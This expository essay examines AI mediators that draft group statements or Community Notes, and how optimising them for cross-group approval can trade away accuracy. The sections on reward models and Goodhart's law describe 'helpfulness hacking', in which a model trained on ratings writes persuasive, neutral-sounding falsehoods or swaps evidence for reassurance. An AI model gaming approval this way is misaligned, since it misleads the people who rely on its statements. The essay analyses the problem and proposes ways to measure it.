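# When agreement and truth come apart in machine-mediated deliberation

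## What machine-mediated deliberation is and how it can lose accuracy

Machine-mediated deliberation is group discussion or decision-making in which an AI system, called a machine mediator, reads the members' views and then writes, selects or steers what they will agree on. Most machine mediators run on large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their designers judge them mainly by whether people who disagree with one another all accept a draft. But people can approve of a text that is false or omits something important, so a mediator can become better at winning approval without becoming more accurate.

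Between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza, more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders took part in an online process that the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society organisations, helped to run. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. Participants answered open questions and voted on one another's answers. Software selected the answers that seemed to have support on every side, and a language model from OpenAI's GPT-4 series condensed them into short statements. Native speakers compared the drafts with the original answers, and Israeli and Palestinian reviewers went over them together before everyone voted on the statements.

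The organisers scored each statement by its support in the least supportive of three groups: Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. A demand for "an immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages" scored 92%. The lowest score among the ten published statements was 84%, for a call to end occupation and settlement expansion.

Agreement is a sensible thing to measure for statements like these, since a demand for a ceasefire is neither true nor false. But another of the demands, for an international fund to lay the foundations of a long-term solution, rests on the assumption that such a fund would help, which the vote did not test.

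### Three roles

In the peacebuilders' process, the machine wrote group statements, which are texts that a group considers as its shared position. This is the role researchers have studied most directly, above all with Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. In some versions, participants criticise the draft and the system revises it, a step that *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes for the Habermas Machine. Much of the appeal is scale. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that an AI mediator can synthesise hundreds or thousands of opinions, which no human facilitator could do. The system's drafting also determines which of the members' facts and reasons stay in the text, and with a thousand contributors hardly anyone will notice what was left out.

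A machine mediator can instead facilitate a discussion as it happens. It gives people turns, draws out quiet members, sums up the points so far and suggests when to move to a decision. Although it may never write the conclusion, it still influences which facts come up, because a facilitator that pushes for agreement can end the discussion before a member has mentioned something only they know.

The third role is writing notes that opposing raters must approve. On the social media platform X, contributors to Community Notes add context to misleading posts. A note gets helpful status, and is shown to everyone, only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to submit notes written by their AI systems. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) explains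 that human ratings still decide which notes appear, and that AI writers with a better record of approval may submit more notes. In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes. According to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), X's model Grok drafts these notes, and contributors refine them through ratings and suggestions. Unlike many group statements, a note is meant to convey facts, so the programme fails at its purpose if raters approve a false one.

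### How approval becomes a reward

Human ratings are costly, slow and inconsistent, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts it in an introduction to the subject, and a developer may need millions of them. The usual remedy is a reward model: a second AI model that learns to predict human approval and then stands in for the raters. Its training data are comparisons. For a prompt x, a person sees two responses and prefers y to y′. The reward model gives each response a number r, and the standard method treats the probability of that preference as

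σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)),

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model to make the preferences that people actually expressed as probable as possible. The number r therefore has no meaning beyond "people would probably prefer this".

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes several ways developers use these predictions. In the simplest, best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N responses, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. This leaves the language model unchanged. In rejection sampling, developers train the language model on its own top-scoring responses, so that later responses resemble them. Reinforcement learning continuously adjusts the language model toward whatever earns a higher score.

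Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, adapted the method to groups. Members of a small group in the United Kingdom each wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the speed limit. A language model read the opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements. The reward model then took one member's opinion and one candidate and predicted how far that member would agree, and it repeated this for every member and every candidate. A formula combined the predictions into a single score for the group:

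W = [(1/n) Σ uᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

Here uᵢ is the predicted agreement of member i, n is the number of members, and α sets how strongly W penalizes inequality between them. When α is 0, W is the plain average. As α grows, the least satisfied members count more, and in the limit W depends only on the least satisfied member. The group received the candidate statement with the highest W. Members rated the statements they saw on a seven-point scale, and during training those ratings were fed back into the reward model.

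Nothing in this procedure depends on whether the statement is true, and the designers were open about this. Bakker and colleagues say their system draws its legitimacy from the group's agreement, whereas earlier systems drew theirs from outside sources that people generally accept as truthful.

### The bridging score

The peacebuilders' vote and the Community Notes rule both reward cross-group approval, that is, approval from people on opposing sides of a dispute. A number that is high only when the opposing groups both approve is a bridging score. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, give the simplest definition. If pA is the share of group A that agrees with a statement and pB the share of group B, the score is

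min(pA, pB),

the lower of the two. With more than two groups it is the lowest of all the shares, which is how Konya and colleagues used it. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), an earlier application, notes that the measure in effect treats whole groups as if they were individuals. A small group thus has the same power to sink a statement as a large one.

Polis, an online platform for large public consultations, instead multiplies the shares together, a choice that *Community by Design* (2025) calls "largely ad hoc". Another formula, pApB + (1 − pA)(1 − pB), gives a higher score when the two groups respond alike, whether they accept or reject. Three invented drafts show how the measures differ.

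| Draft | pA | pB | Average | min(pA, pB) | pA × pB | pApB + (1 − pA)(1 − pB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular with A only | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Fairly popular with both | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Unpopular with both | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.82 |

The first and second drafts have the same average but different minimums. The last formula gives its highest score to a draft that almost nobody likes, so it is not a bridging score in the sense above. Community Notes has a similar aim but uses a more elaborate statistical model, which infers the opposing sides from past ratings.

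### Values and the facts under them

The absence of truth from these formulas matters when the group is discussing a question that has a right answer. Lambert compares two requests to a chatbot. A short poem about an optimistic goldfish can be judged only by what readers prefer, but a request for the name of the president of the United States has a right answer. A reward model gives the same kind of numerical score to responses in both cases.

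Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher after whom DeepMind's system is named, drew a related distinction between claims to truth and claims to rightness. "There is a mug on the desk" is a claim to truth (Epoché Magazine, 2023), while claims to rightness concern what people should do, or what is good, in a given situation. Political theorists also differ over what deliberation is for. Estlund and Landemore recount in *The Epistemic Value of Democratic Deliberation* that early defenders of deliberative democracy mostly valued it for the respect and equality it expresses, or for the mutual understanding and consensus it can bring. Others now think the main purpose of deliberation is to figure out the truth. A mediator that produces agreement may satisfy someone who holds the first view, but agreement alone is not enough on the second.

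Most political questions mix claims of value with claims of fact. How much extra travel time a town should accept for safer streets is a question of value, and if the residents settle it by agreement, there may be no higher authority to appeal to. But their judgment rests on a factual premise, which is a claim that can be checked. Here the premise is that a lower speed limit would reduce deaths, and the residents could be wrong about it even if they all agree.

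A group can also make progress without resolving every disagreement. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, argue that people can keep their differing values, beliefs and preferences while reaching what they call meta-consensus. In its epistemic form, people who hold different beliefs agree on which of the disputed beliefs are credible. A mediator could aim for this and report that the residents disagree about the speed limit but accept the same evidence on road deaths. Such a report is less ambitious than a joint position but perhaps more useful.

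### Four ways to lose accuracy

A statement is accurate here to the extent that it is true, includes the facts that matter, and is precise enough to check. Its acceptability is how likely the people it addresses are to approve it, whether or not it is true. A draft can become more acceptable but less accurate in at least four ways.

**It can repeat a shared error**, a false belief among people on both sides of the dispute. Suppose the left and the right in some country both believe that foreign aid takes up a quarter of the budget, when it takes up a hundredth. A draft that proposes to fund hospitals from "the quarter we spend on aid" would offend neither side. The correct figure might even lose the draft some votes, because everyone would think it was wrong.

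**It can leave out an unwelcome fact.** An example in Bakker and colleagues' paper comes close to this. Three people gave opinions on lowering the speed limit, and one supported it partly because fewer people would die on the roads. The model's draft described current limits as "appropriate" and recommended stricter enforcement and more education about fuel efficiency and pollution, but didn't mention deaths. We can't tell from one example why the model dropped the point, but the omission removed the strongest factual premise against the draft's conclusion. Neutral wording can have a similar effect. Konya and colleagues left the word "occupation" out of their own prose to be impartial, while acknowledging that it has recognised significance in international law. They had good reasons in that setting, but a mediator that avoided such words by habit would remove information as well as offence.

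**It can become vague.** "The university will maintain a welcoming environment" may satisfy both the students who want a speaker banned and those who want the speaker heard, because each group can read its own policy into it. Dong and colleagues explain that ambiguity is attractive because it lets people who share broad goals put off their disagreement about details. Konya and colleagues expect that scoring statements only by agreement will favour bland ones. If a statement rules nothing out, nobody can check whether it is accurate. Vagueness is not a fault in itself, though, and lawmakers sometimes use it deliberately so that a rule can adapt to new circumstances.

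**It can give a settled question false balance.** The sentence "Experts disagree about whether vaccines cause autism" in a draft seems fair to both camps but misrepresents the evidence.

A fact-checker going through a draft line by line would find the wrong budget figure and probably the false balance. The omission and the vague promise would be hard to catch, since every sentence in such a draft may be true. To find a missing fact, the checker has to know what the draft should have contained.

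### Why opposing groups might protect accuracy

There is a serious case that requiring approval from both groups can improve accuracy. People are often quick to find fault with claims that help their opponents, so each group may catch partisan falsehoods that the other would let through. Suppose 90% of group A approves a false claim that flatters it, but members of group B look into the claim and find the mistake, and only 20% of B approves. The claim's bridging score is 0.20. A duller but truer statement with 60% approval in each group scores 0.60 and ranks higher. If only A rated the statements, the false claim would rank first.

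The argument also applies to some of the other failures. A group whose best evidence is missing from a draft can vote the draft down or ask for a revision. Vague wording may also backfire, since it may leave both sides unsure what they would be agreeing to. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) defends a system in which people and AI models both write notes but only people rate them. Raters can attach a reason, such as "Incorrect information", to a low rating. The paper suggests that feedback from such a varied community could train models to write notes that are accurate as well as widely acceptable.

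How well this protection works depends on why people reject claims. Members of B may reject a claim because it is false or because it helps A, and the score is the same either way. The check therefore favours accuracy only to the extent that people find it harder to reject an unwelcome truth than an unwelcome falsehood, and it does not catch errors that both groups share. It also requires raters who can spot mistakes. Li and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model optimised for high ratings learns to write notes that are persuasive, apparently neutral and wrong. They expect the danger to grow as models get better at assembling what looks like solid evidence for almost any claim.

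## When agreement is evidence of truth, and what selecting for it does

Requiring approval from opposing groups can protect accuracy only if the groups make different mistakes. The mathematics goes back to the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher who asked in 1785 how likely a majority is to be right. Suppose 11 people vote on a yes-or-no question, each with a 60% chance of being right. Their errors are independent, meaning that one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. The majority will be right about 75% of the time. With 101 such voters, the figure is about 98%, and it approaches 100% as the group grows.

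By the same arithmetic, a majority is less reliable than its individual members when each does worse than a coin toss. If each of the 11 voters has a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right about 25% of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further. The theorem also applies only to questions that have a right answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls its central philosophical commitment. In the speed-limit example, it could apply to the number of deaths but not to the value of travel time, unless that also has a correct answer.

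### Errors with a common cause

Voters can make the same mistake without talking to each other. If a witness lies convincingly, every juror who hears the testimony is likely to go wrong, even in a secret ballot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists other causes of shared error, such as shared concepts and methods, or noise and heat in the room. Because voters tend to err together in these cases, a majority offers less protection against error than Condorcet's figures suggest.

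Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove a more modest theorem, which they sum up as "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". Suppose the evidence that everyone shares is sound on 80% of questions, where each voter has a 60% chance of being right, and misleading on the other 20%, where the chance is 40%. The majority of eleven voters will be right about 65% of the time, and the majority of a million about 80%. The million can't do better because they all rely on the same evidence.

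A machine mediator can itself be a common cause of agreement. If a thousand people read the same AI-written summary before they vote, a mistake in it can mislead all of them, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than a thousand independent judgments would be.

Suppose two groups each approve 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones. Approval from one group doubles the odds that a claim is true. How much the second group's approval adds depends on how the two groups' errors are related.

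| How the groups' errors are related | True claims both approve | False claims both approve | Odds in favour of truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully shared | 80% | 40% | 2 to 1 |
| Independent | 64% | 16% | 4 to 1 |
| Opposed | 64% | 7% | about 9 to 1 |

If the groups react identically to every claim, the second approval adds nothing to the first. If their errors are independent, both approve 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of true claims and 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of false ones. The last row describes partisan error. Half of the false claims flatter group A and half flatter group B, and each group approves 70% of the falsehoods that flatter it but only 10% of those that flatter the other side. That still averages 40%, but now both groups approve just 0.7 × 0.1 = 7% of the false claims. (I.e. the row assumes that partisanship doesn't affect how people rate true claims.)

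So cross-group approval removes partisan errors but leaves shared ones. The ratio of 2 to 1 may be too high for a shared error, because two sides that firmly believe a falsehood may approve it more often than a truth that surprises them. Joint approval would then be evidence that a claim is false.

### Why unanimous agreement can be weaker evidence

Errors can also spread from one person to another. At the start of the 20th century the physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, which did not exist. Several other French physicists then reported seeing N-rays too, presumably because of Blondlot's standing. In *Consensus versus Unanimity*, Dellsén uses the case to argue that a large majority with a few dissenters is often better evidence than complete agreement. Pressure to conform is strongest when everyone else agrees, so unanimity raises the suspicion that people copied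 one another. Dellsén therefore thinks that 97% agreement on human-caused warming, among climate studies that take a position, is more convincing to an outsider than 100% would be.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Eleven experts each have a 60% chance of being right about a claim that is initially as likely to be true as false. There's a 90% chance that they all judged it independently, and a 10% chance that ten of them simply copied the first. If they vote 11 to 0 in favour, there's only a 61% chance that the claim is true, because copying is by far the most likely explanation for a unanimous vote. If they vote 10 to 1 in favour, they can't all have copied, and the chance rises to 97%. The example is extreme, since real conformity is rarely so complete that one dissenter would rule it out. Dellsén also limits the argument to questions on which experts might plausibly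 be wrong, which excludes the shape of the Earth.

Roy Baharad reaches a similar conclusion about juries in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Informative jury disagreement* (2025). Past some threshold, further votes to convict barely raise the probability of guilt. A vote to acquit is direct evidence of innocence, but it also indicates that the jurors were not herding, which can make the votes to convict more credible.

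This matters for mediators that revise a draft until the objections stop. The remaining dissent was evidence about how the others had reached their views, and revising the draft removes that evidence. But an objector may have dropped the objection because the new draft was better.

Hedden goes further in *Should juries deliberate?* and opposes jury deliberation, partly because discussion destroys the independence that the favourable theorems require. But discussion also lets jurors share what each of them noticed, so each judges on more evidence. The jurors' errors become more alike and perhaps rarer, and the theorems don't determine which effect is larger.

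### Consensus and truth in philosophy

The arguments so far treat agreement as evidence of truth. Jürgen Habermas once proposed a closer connection. In his account from the early 1970s, a true statement is one that everyone who could take part in the discussion would agree to if they were swayed only by reasons. He called the conditions for such a discussion an "ideal speech situation". An ordinary vote would not meet these conditions, since voters may be badly informed, tired or afraid of their neighbours.

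Even after an ideal discussion, people with excellent reasons for a belief may meet a new argument that defeats it. The argument changes whether their belief is justified without changing the fact in dispute. Critics concluded that Habermas had described what justifies a claim, not what makes it true, and he came to agree that the two differ. Habermas (2003), in *Truth and Justification*, returned to the question of how the world can exist independently of our attempts to describe it. Galán Vélez (2014), in *Verdad pragmática y verdad consensual en Habermas*, reads the book as abandoning the consensus theory of truth. Habermas continued to tie moral rightness to ideal agreement, however. On his later view, agreement under good conditions might settle what a town ought to do about its streets, but it could not make a false estimate of road deaths true.

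Habermas also cared about how people come to agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* explains that in what he called strategic action, one person gets another's cooperation by appealing to their desires and fears. In communicative action, people cooperate because they accept that the goal is reasonable. A system that picks its words for their predicted approval is closer to strategic action, unless the words win approval by giving people good reasons, and the approval score doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

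*Pluralism Against the Demand for Consensus* (Rescher, 1993) rejects the search for consensus altogether, including the idealised agreement in Habermas's theory, but also opposes what Nicholas Rescher saw as a facile relativism that treats every opinion as equally good. Rescher instead recommended acquiescence, in which people accept an arrangement they "can live with" because the available alternatives are worse, although none of them thinks it the best. This is a sensible way to run a divided society, but it means that a vote for a group statement may express either belief in the statement or mere willingness to put up with it, and only belief bears on whether the statement's factual premises are true.

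The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, asks what an outsider can conclude from a consensus without being able to check the claim directly. He treats a group's consensus as something the members have jointly accepted as their position, which they can do without each believing it. An outsider may infer that the consensus rests on knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation for it. That means ruling out some others:

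- The group was lucky, like someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock.
- Something misled the members systematically, such as bad evidence or a bias they shared.
- They had reasons to agree that had nothing to do with truth. Miller's example is a 1956 report on atomic radiation by the US National Academy of Sciences. The geneticists who wrote it hid major disagreements about safe doses, partly because they feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject for themselves.

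Miller gives three conditions that together make knowledge the best explanation of agreement. The parties must mean the same things by their terms and use the same standards of evidence. Several different kinds of evidence must seem to support the conclusion. And the people who agree must be socially diverse, for example in who funds them. If the tobacco industry had funded every study concluding that passive smoking doesn't cause cancer, the variety of the studies would no longer be reassuring.

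A machine mediator's group statement could easily fail the first of these. In 1994 a United Nations conference in Cairo produced a consensus document on population. Saul Halfon, cited by Miller, argued that the document worked largely because terms such as "family planning" and "women's empowerment" stayed open to interpretation. Approval of such terms isn't evidence for any one claim, because people can interpret them differently.

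Cross-group approval looks best on the third condition, since opposing groups are diverse by definition. But they may not differ in the respect that matters. Left and right can disagree about taxes while getting their idea of the foreign aid budget from the same headlines. People can also accept the same falsehood for different reasons. Miller recounts that for about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers, when most were due to bacteria. A prominent scientist had apparently refuted the bacterial theory, physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive, and drug companies earned more from antacids, which patients kept taking, than they could from a single course of antibiotics. These influences were independent of each other but all favoured the same mistake, so errors from independent sources don't necessarily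 cancel out.

Miller's *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent* describes Jacob Stegenga's reply that a group can do without diversity if its procedures take in all the available evidence, judge it by several criteria and limit how freely members can interpret it. Miriam Solomon doubts that consensus meetings add much knowledge. Solomon argues that a consensus statement is premature when the evidence is insufficient and redundant when it is clear, so meetings help only when there is enough evidence but people have not yet seen what it shows. Laszlo Kosolosky and Jeroen Van Bouwel answer that meetings can also address policy questions that ordinary research doesn't cover. That seems right for most of the questions people bring to a machine mediator, although Solomon's point still applies to the factual premises behind those questions.

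According to Miller, John Beatty and Alfred Moore argue in *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010) that serious criticism requires people who are genuinely committed to a dissenting view, and that a discussion including such people may never end in consensus. They propose that the group could instead agree that its deliberation was adequate, and on that basis let a theory stand as its position while some members still reject it. This resembles Dryzek and Niemeyer's meta-consensus, but here the members agree about the quality of the process. Miller is unsure how realistic the proposal is. To apply it, a mediator would need to ask people a second question, such as whether the group had considered the best evidence against the draft.

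Committed dissenters can also make a group less likely to find the truth. In computer simulations by Kevin Zollman that Miller describes, a scientific community usually finds the truth if its members hold strong views or if news travels fast between them, but not if both are the case. People with weaker beliefs then give them up too early, including some beliefs that are true. Machine mediators are meant partly to speed up communication in large groups, so they could worsen this problem when participants hold strong views.

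### Separately approved claims that contradict each other

Even if every claim in a group statement has strong support, the claims may be inconsistent with one another. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives the example of three employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They all think the sacrifice is justified only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable.

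| | Serious danger? | Effective device? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each employee's votes are consistent, but a majority accepts each of the three reasons for the sacrifice while every employee rejects the sacrifice itself. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma, because the group must either override its members' votes on something or contradict itself.

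They also prove that changing the voting rule does not solve the problem. No procedure can accept every combination of consistent individual judgments, treat all members alike, apply the same rule to every claim, and always produce a complete and consistent group position. A group that adopts only what all its members accept avoids contradictions but leaves many questions unanswered.

Higher levels of approval can rule out contradictions. If the shares of people who reject each claim add up to less than 100%, at least one person accepts every claim, so the claims must be consistent if that person's views are. The employees just miss this threshold, because a third of them reject each of the three reasons and nobody rejects the conclusion "no sacrifice", which makes exactly 100%. For ten claims with 85% support each, the total is 150%, so the set could contain a contradiction despite looking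 like a broad consensus.

A mediator's risk of producing a contradictory statement depends on what people vote on. In the Israeli and Palestinian process, software selected answers one at a time before combining them. In Bakker and colleagues' groups, people rated whole drafts, which gave them a chance to notice parts that didn't fit together. If the claims are factual, a contradiction also means that at least one of them must be false.

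### Choosing among drafts

Condorcet's voters judge a question that somebody else has put to them. A machine mediator can produce many answers and keep the one that people like best, and this selection has effects of its own. Return to the country where both left and right put foreign aid at a quarter of the budget instead of a hundredth. A mediator offers them three drafts on how to pay for hospitals:

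- **Accurate:** aid is a hundredth of the budget, so cutting it would raise little and the hospitals need a tax rise.
- **Vague:** the country should fund its hospitals through responsible budgeting.
- **False but pleasing to both:** the hospitals can have part of the quarter now spent on aid.

Group A generally favours higher taxes and group B opposes them. The approval rates are invented.

| Draft | Approval in A | Approval in B | Bridging score (the lower of the two) |
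|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 90% | 35% | 35% |
| Vague | 70% | 65% | 65% |
| False but pleasing to both | 75% | 80% | 75% |

The bridging score selects the false draft. Averaging or multiplying the two rates would select it too, so a different formula would not help. If A alone had voted, the accurate draft would have won, but only because A happened to like its conclusion. Having a fact-checker throw out the false draft would not be enough either, because the vague one would then come first.

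A single table can show that this is possible but not how often to expect it. For that we need to know how approval and accuracy vary together across drafts. Suppose a model writes 16 drafts, the number that Bakker and colleagues used, and the mediator keeps the most approved. If approval follows a bell curve, the winner will on average be about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. (A standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores are spread.) The expected change in accuracy is

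ρ × 1.77 standard deviations,

where ρ is the correlation between approval and accuracy. It runs from −1, when the most approved drafts are always the least accurate, to 1, when the two rise together perfectly. The formula works because ρ is the share of a draft's lead in approval that we should expect to find in its accuracy, provided the relationship between them is a straight line. The same calculation for other numbers of drafts gives:

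| Drafts to choose from | Gain in approval | Change in accuracy if ρ = 0.5 | Change in accuracy if ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1.03 | +0.51 | −0.21 |
| 16 | +1.77 | +0.88 | −0.35 |
| 100 | +2.51 | +1.25 | −0.50 |

Selecting by approval therefore raises accuracy even when the correlation is imperfect, as long as it is positive. At 0.5, approval is a rather poor guide to accuracy, but the selected draft is still more accurate than a typical one. The gain is smaller than the full 1.77 that choosing by accuracy directly would have achieved, and critics of approval-based systems sometimes mistake this shortfall for a decline. If the correlation is negative, selecting by approval lowers accuracy, and the loss grows with the number of drafts.

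When a reward model chooses, the relevant correlation is between accuracy and the approval the model predicts. This could be lower than the correlation between accuracy and people's actual approval, for example if the reward model has learned that people like a confident tone but not that they sometimes check figures.

### When approval and accuracy conflict at the margin

The straight-line assumption may well fail among the most approved drafts. Suppose five drafts score 20, 40, 60, 70 and 75 for approval, and 20, 50, 90, 70 and 40 for accuracy, in the same order. The first two are unpopular because they are muddled and get their facts wrong. The third is clear and correct. The last two win a little more approval by dropping facts that one side dislikes. Approval and accuracy are positively correlated across all five drafts, at about 0.56, but the most approved draft scores only 40 for accuracy,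 which is below the average of 54 and less than half the third draft's score.

Approval and accuracy rise together while the mediator is removing plain faults. They conflict at the margin once the only way to gain more approval is to sacrifice something true. A mediator that chose between two drafts might never reach that point, but one that chose among a thousand probably would. So a test that finds a substantial correlation between approval and accuracy among ordinary drafts doesn't establish that strong selection for approval is safe.

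### When the reward changes what gets written

Training a model on approval, unlike choosing among finished drafts, changes what it writes next. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 economic model describes a similar effect in workers whose employer can measure only some of their tasks. If the tasks compete for a worker's time, a bonus for the measured ones draws effort away from the rest. For example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. When the unmeasured work is important enough, the employer can do better by paying a flat wage.

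Suppose a language model writes a group statement limited to 100 words. Every ten words of reassurance add 3 points of approval, while every ten words of evidence add 1 point of approval and 5 points of accuracy. If the model divides the space equally, the statement gets 20 points of approval and 25 of accuracy. If approval is the only reward, training will push the model towards filling the whole statement with reassurance, for 30 points of approval and none of accuracy. People in this example like evidence, and a study that asked them would find that they do, but reassurance adds more approval per word.

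The comparison with teachers also suggests a limit to the worry. A teacher on a flat wage may teach well out of pride in the job, and a language model may similarly start with a habit of accuracy from its earlier training. Inaccurate drafts would then have to win enough extra approval to overcome that habit. If accurate drafts win just as much approval, training for approval doesn't push the model away from accuracy.

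Goodhart's law is the popular name for such failures. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants, which have different implications for a mediator.

In the regressional variant, the measure is the goal plus some noise, so selecting for a high measure favors high values of both. The winning draft is then less accurate than its approval suggests, though still more accurate than average, as in the calculation with a correlation of 0.5. In the extremal variant, the measure is related to the goal over the ordinary range, but that relationship fails at the highest values, as with the five drafts above.

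In the causal variant, the measure is correlated with the goal but doesn't produce it. If careful writers tend to be both polite and accurate, for example, polite drafts will be more accurate on average, but training a model to be polite would raise its approval without correcting any of its figures. In the adversarial variant, somebody with a different goal learns how the measure works and exploits it. A lobby group could submit misleading text in the neutral style that raters on both sides are known to like. The adversarial variant requires a person with a motive, whereas the "helpfulness hacking" that Li and colleagues warn about could come from optimisation alone.

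### Measurements that would tell the cases apart

The approval rate of the winning draft can be equally high in all of these cases, so an evaluation needs a separate measure of accuracy. Experts could list the facts that matter to a question before the mediator writes anything, and score the drafts for errors and omissions without knowing how popular each one was. They would also have to score a sample of the losing drafts, because they can't estimate the correlation between approval and accuracy from the winners alone.

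With those scores, researchers could vary the strength of selection by comparing the accuracy of a randomly chosen draft with that of the most approved draft out of 4, 16 and 100. A steady rise in accuracy would suggest that approval has a useful if imperfect correlation with accuracy, and a steady fall would suggest a negative one. A rise followed by a fall would suggest that the two conflict among the most approved drafts. To detect a change in the model itself, researchers would compare single, unselected drafts of the same length from before and after it was trained on approval. This would show whether the model had begun to replace evidence with reassurance, even if selecting among the old drafts had been harmless.

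To test for shared error, researchers could instead ask both groups what they believe about a set of factual claims, some true and some false, and later place the same claims in draft statements. Dividing the share of true claims that both groups approve by the share of false claims that both approve gives the odds from the first table. Researchers should calculate these odds separately for falsehoods that only one side believes and falsehoods that both believe, since a good overall figure could come entirely from the first kind.

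## Experiments on group discussion, from groupthink to AI facilitators

Long before machine mediators existed, psychologists were studying how the wish to agree can spoil a group's decisions. Irving Janis outlined the best-known theory in 1971. He used the word "groupthink" for what happens when members of a group come to value agreement so highly that they stop criticising their own plans.

### Groupthink and the evidence for it

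Janis worked from historical cases. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998), a review of the research, recounts that he began with four American policy failures: the neglect of Pearl Harbor's defences, the advance into North Korea, the Bay of Pigs invasion and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He compared them with two decisions that turned out well, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis, and later added the Watergate cover-up.

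The comparison suggested four causes: the group is close-knit, it is cut off from outside opinion, its leader promotes a favoured option, and it has no methodical way of reaching decisions. Janis later added stress, similar ideologies and low self-esteem. The theory also includes eight symptoms. Members feel invulnerable and sure of their morality, explain away warnings and stereotype their opponents. They keep their doubts to themselves, press dissenters to conform and shield the group from unwelcome information, so everyone seems to agree.

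This method is flawed because Janis chose most of the cases for their bad outcomes. Someone who knows that the Bay of Pigs invasion failed can easily interpret a quiet meeting as suppressed doubt. According to an article in The Psychologist, a British magazine, Janis also did not write about experiments or surveys, and apparently considered them sterile and artificial.

Tetlock and colleagues later compared ten decisions with profiles of good and bad group processes. They classified Janis's seven cases as he had, but found only weak links between groupthink and either how close the group was or how much outside pressure it faced. McCauley re-examined Janis's cases and concluded that advisers in two of them, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, had gone along in public without being convinced, while advisers in other cases had come to believe in the plan.

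In a laboratory, researchers can vary one suspected cause of groupthink at a time. Esser reviewed eleven such studies, in which the theory's claims about leaders had the most support. Groups with a directive leader usually mentioned fewer facts or considered fewer solutions than groups whose leader invited other views. In Leana's experiment, one of the eleven, groups tended to adopt a solution that their leader had announced early, but members expressed less private agreement with it, so a vote would have overstated how convinced they were.

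The claim about procedures also has some support. Kameda and Sugimori found that groups made worse decisions when they had to be unanimous than when a majority was enough, although their study was not designed to test groupthink.

Janis's claim about group cohesion, which he thought his most important, has little experimental support. Mullen and colleagues combined nine experiments and found no overall relationship between a group's cohesion and the quality of its decisions. In three experiments, close-knit groups censored themselves less than other groups, perhaps because it's easier to object among friends. Only one experiment tested isolation from outsiders, and its results were mixed.

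Turner and Pratkanis (1998) trace the theory's history and the responses to this evidence in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*. With two colleagues, they had earlier argued that members of most laboratory groups hardly see themselves as a group, which would make these experiments a poor test of cohesion. In their own experiments, they gave some groups a shared identity and warned some that a video of any failure would be shown in training classes. Groups with both decided badly, as the theory predicts, but so did groups with neither.

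The experiments therefore support the warning that a leader who pushes an answer can stop a group from considering other answers, which is a narrower claim than Janis's. A machine mediator might do the same if it presents a draft before people have said what they know.

### Hidden profiles

In most real decisions, nobody knows how well the group could have done with a better discussion. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, avoided this problem by giving the group members the facts to discuss. Researchers now call their task a hidden profile, because members can identify the best option only by pooling facts that each of them holds alone.

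Suppose three people must choose between options A and B. Seven equally convincing facts favour A and four favour B. Stasser and Titus show how an experimenter could distribute them:

| | Facts in favour of A | Facts in favour of B | Looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member X | a1, a2, a3 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B |
| Member Y | a1, a4, a5 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B |
| Member Z | a1, a6, a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B |
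| All three together | a1 to a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | A |

Each member sees four facts for B and three for A, and so prefers B. If they tell one another everything, they find seven facts for A and still only four for B. All the facts are true, so the task tests whether a group leaves out something important, not whether it can detect a shared error.

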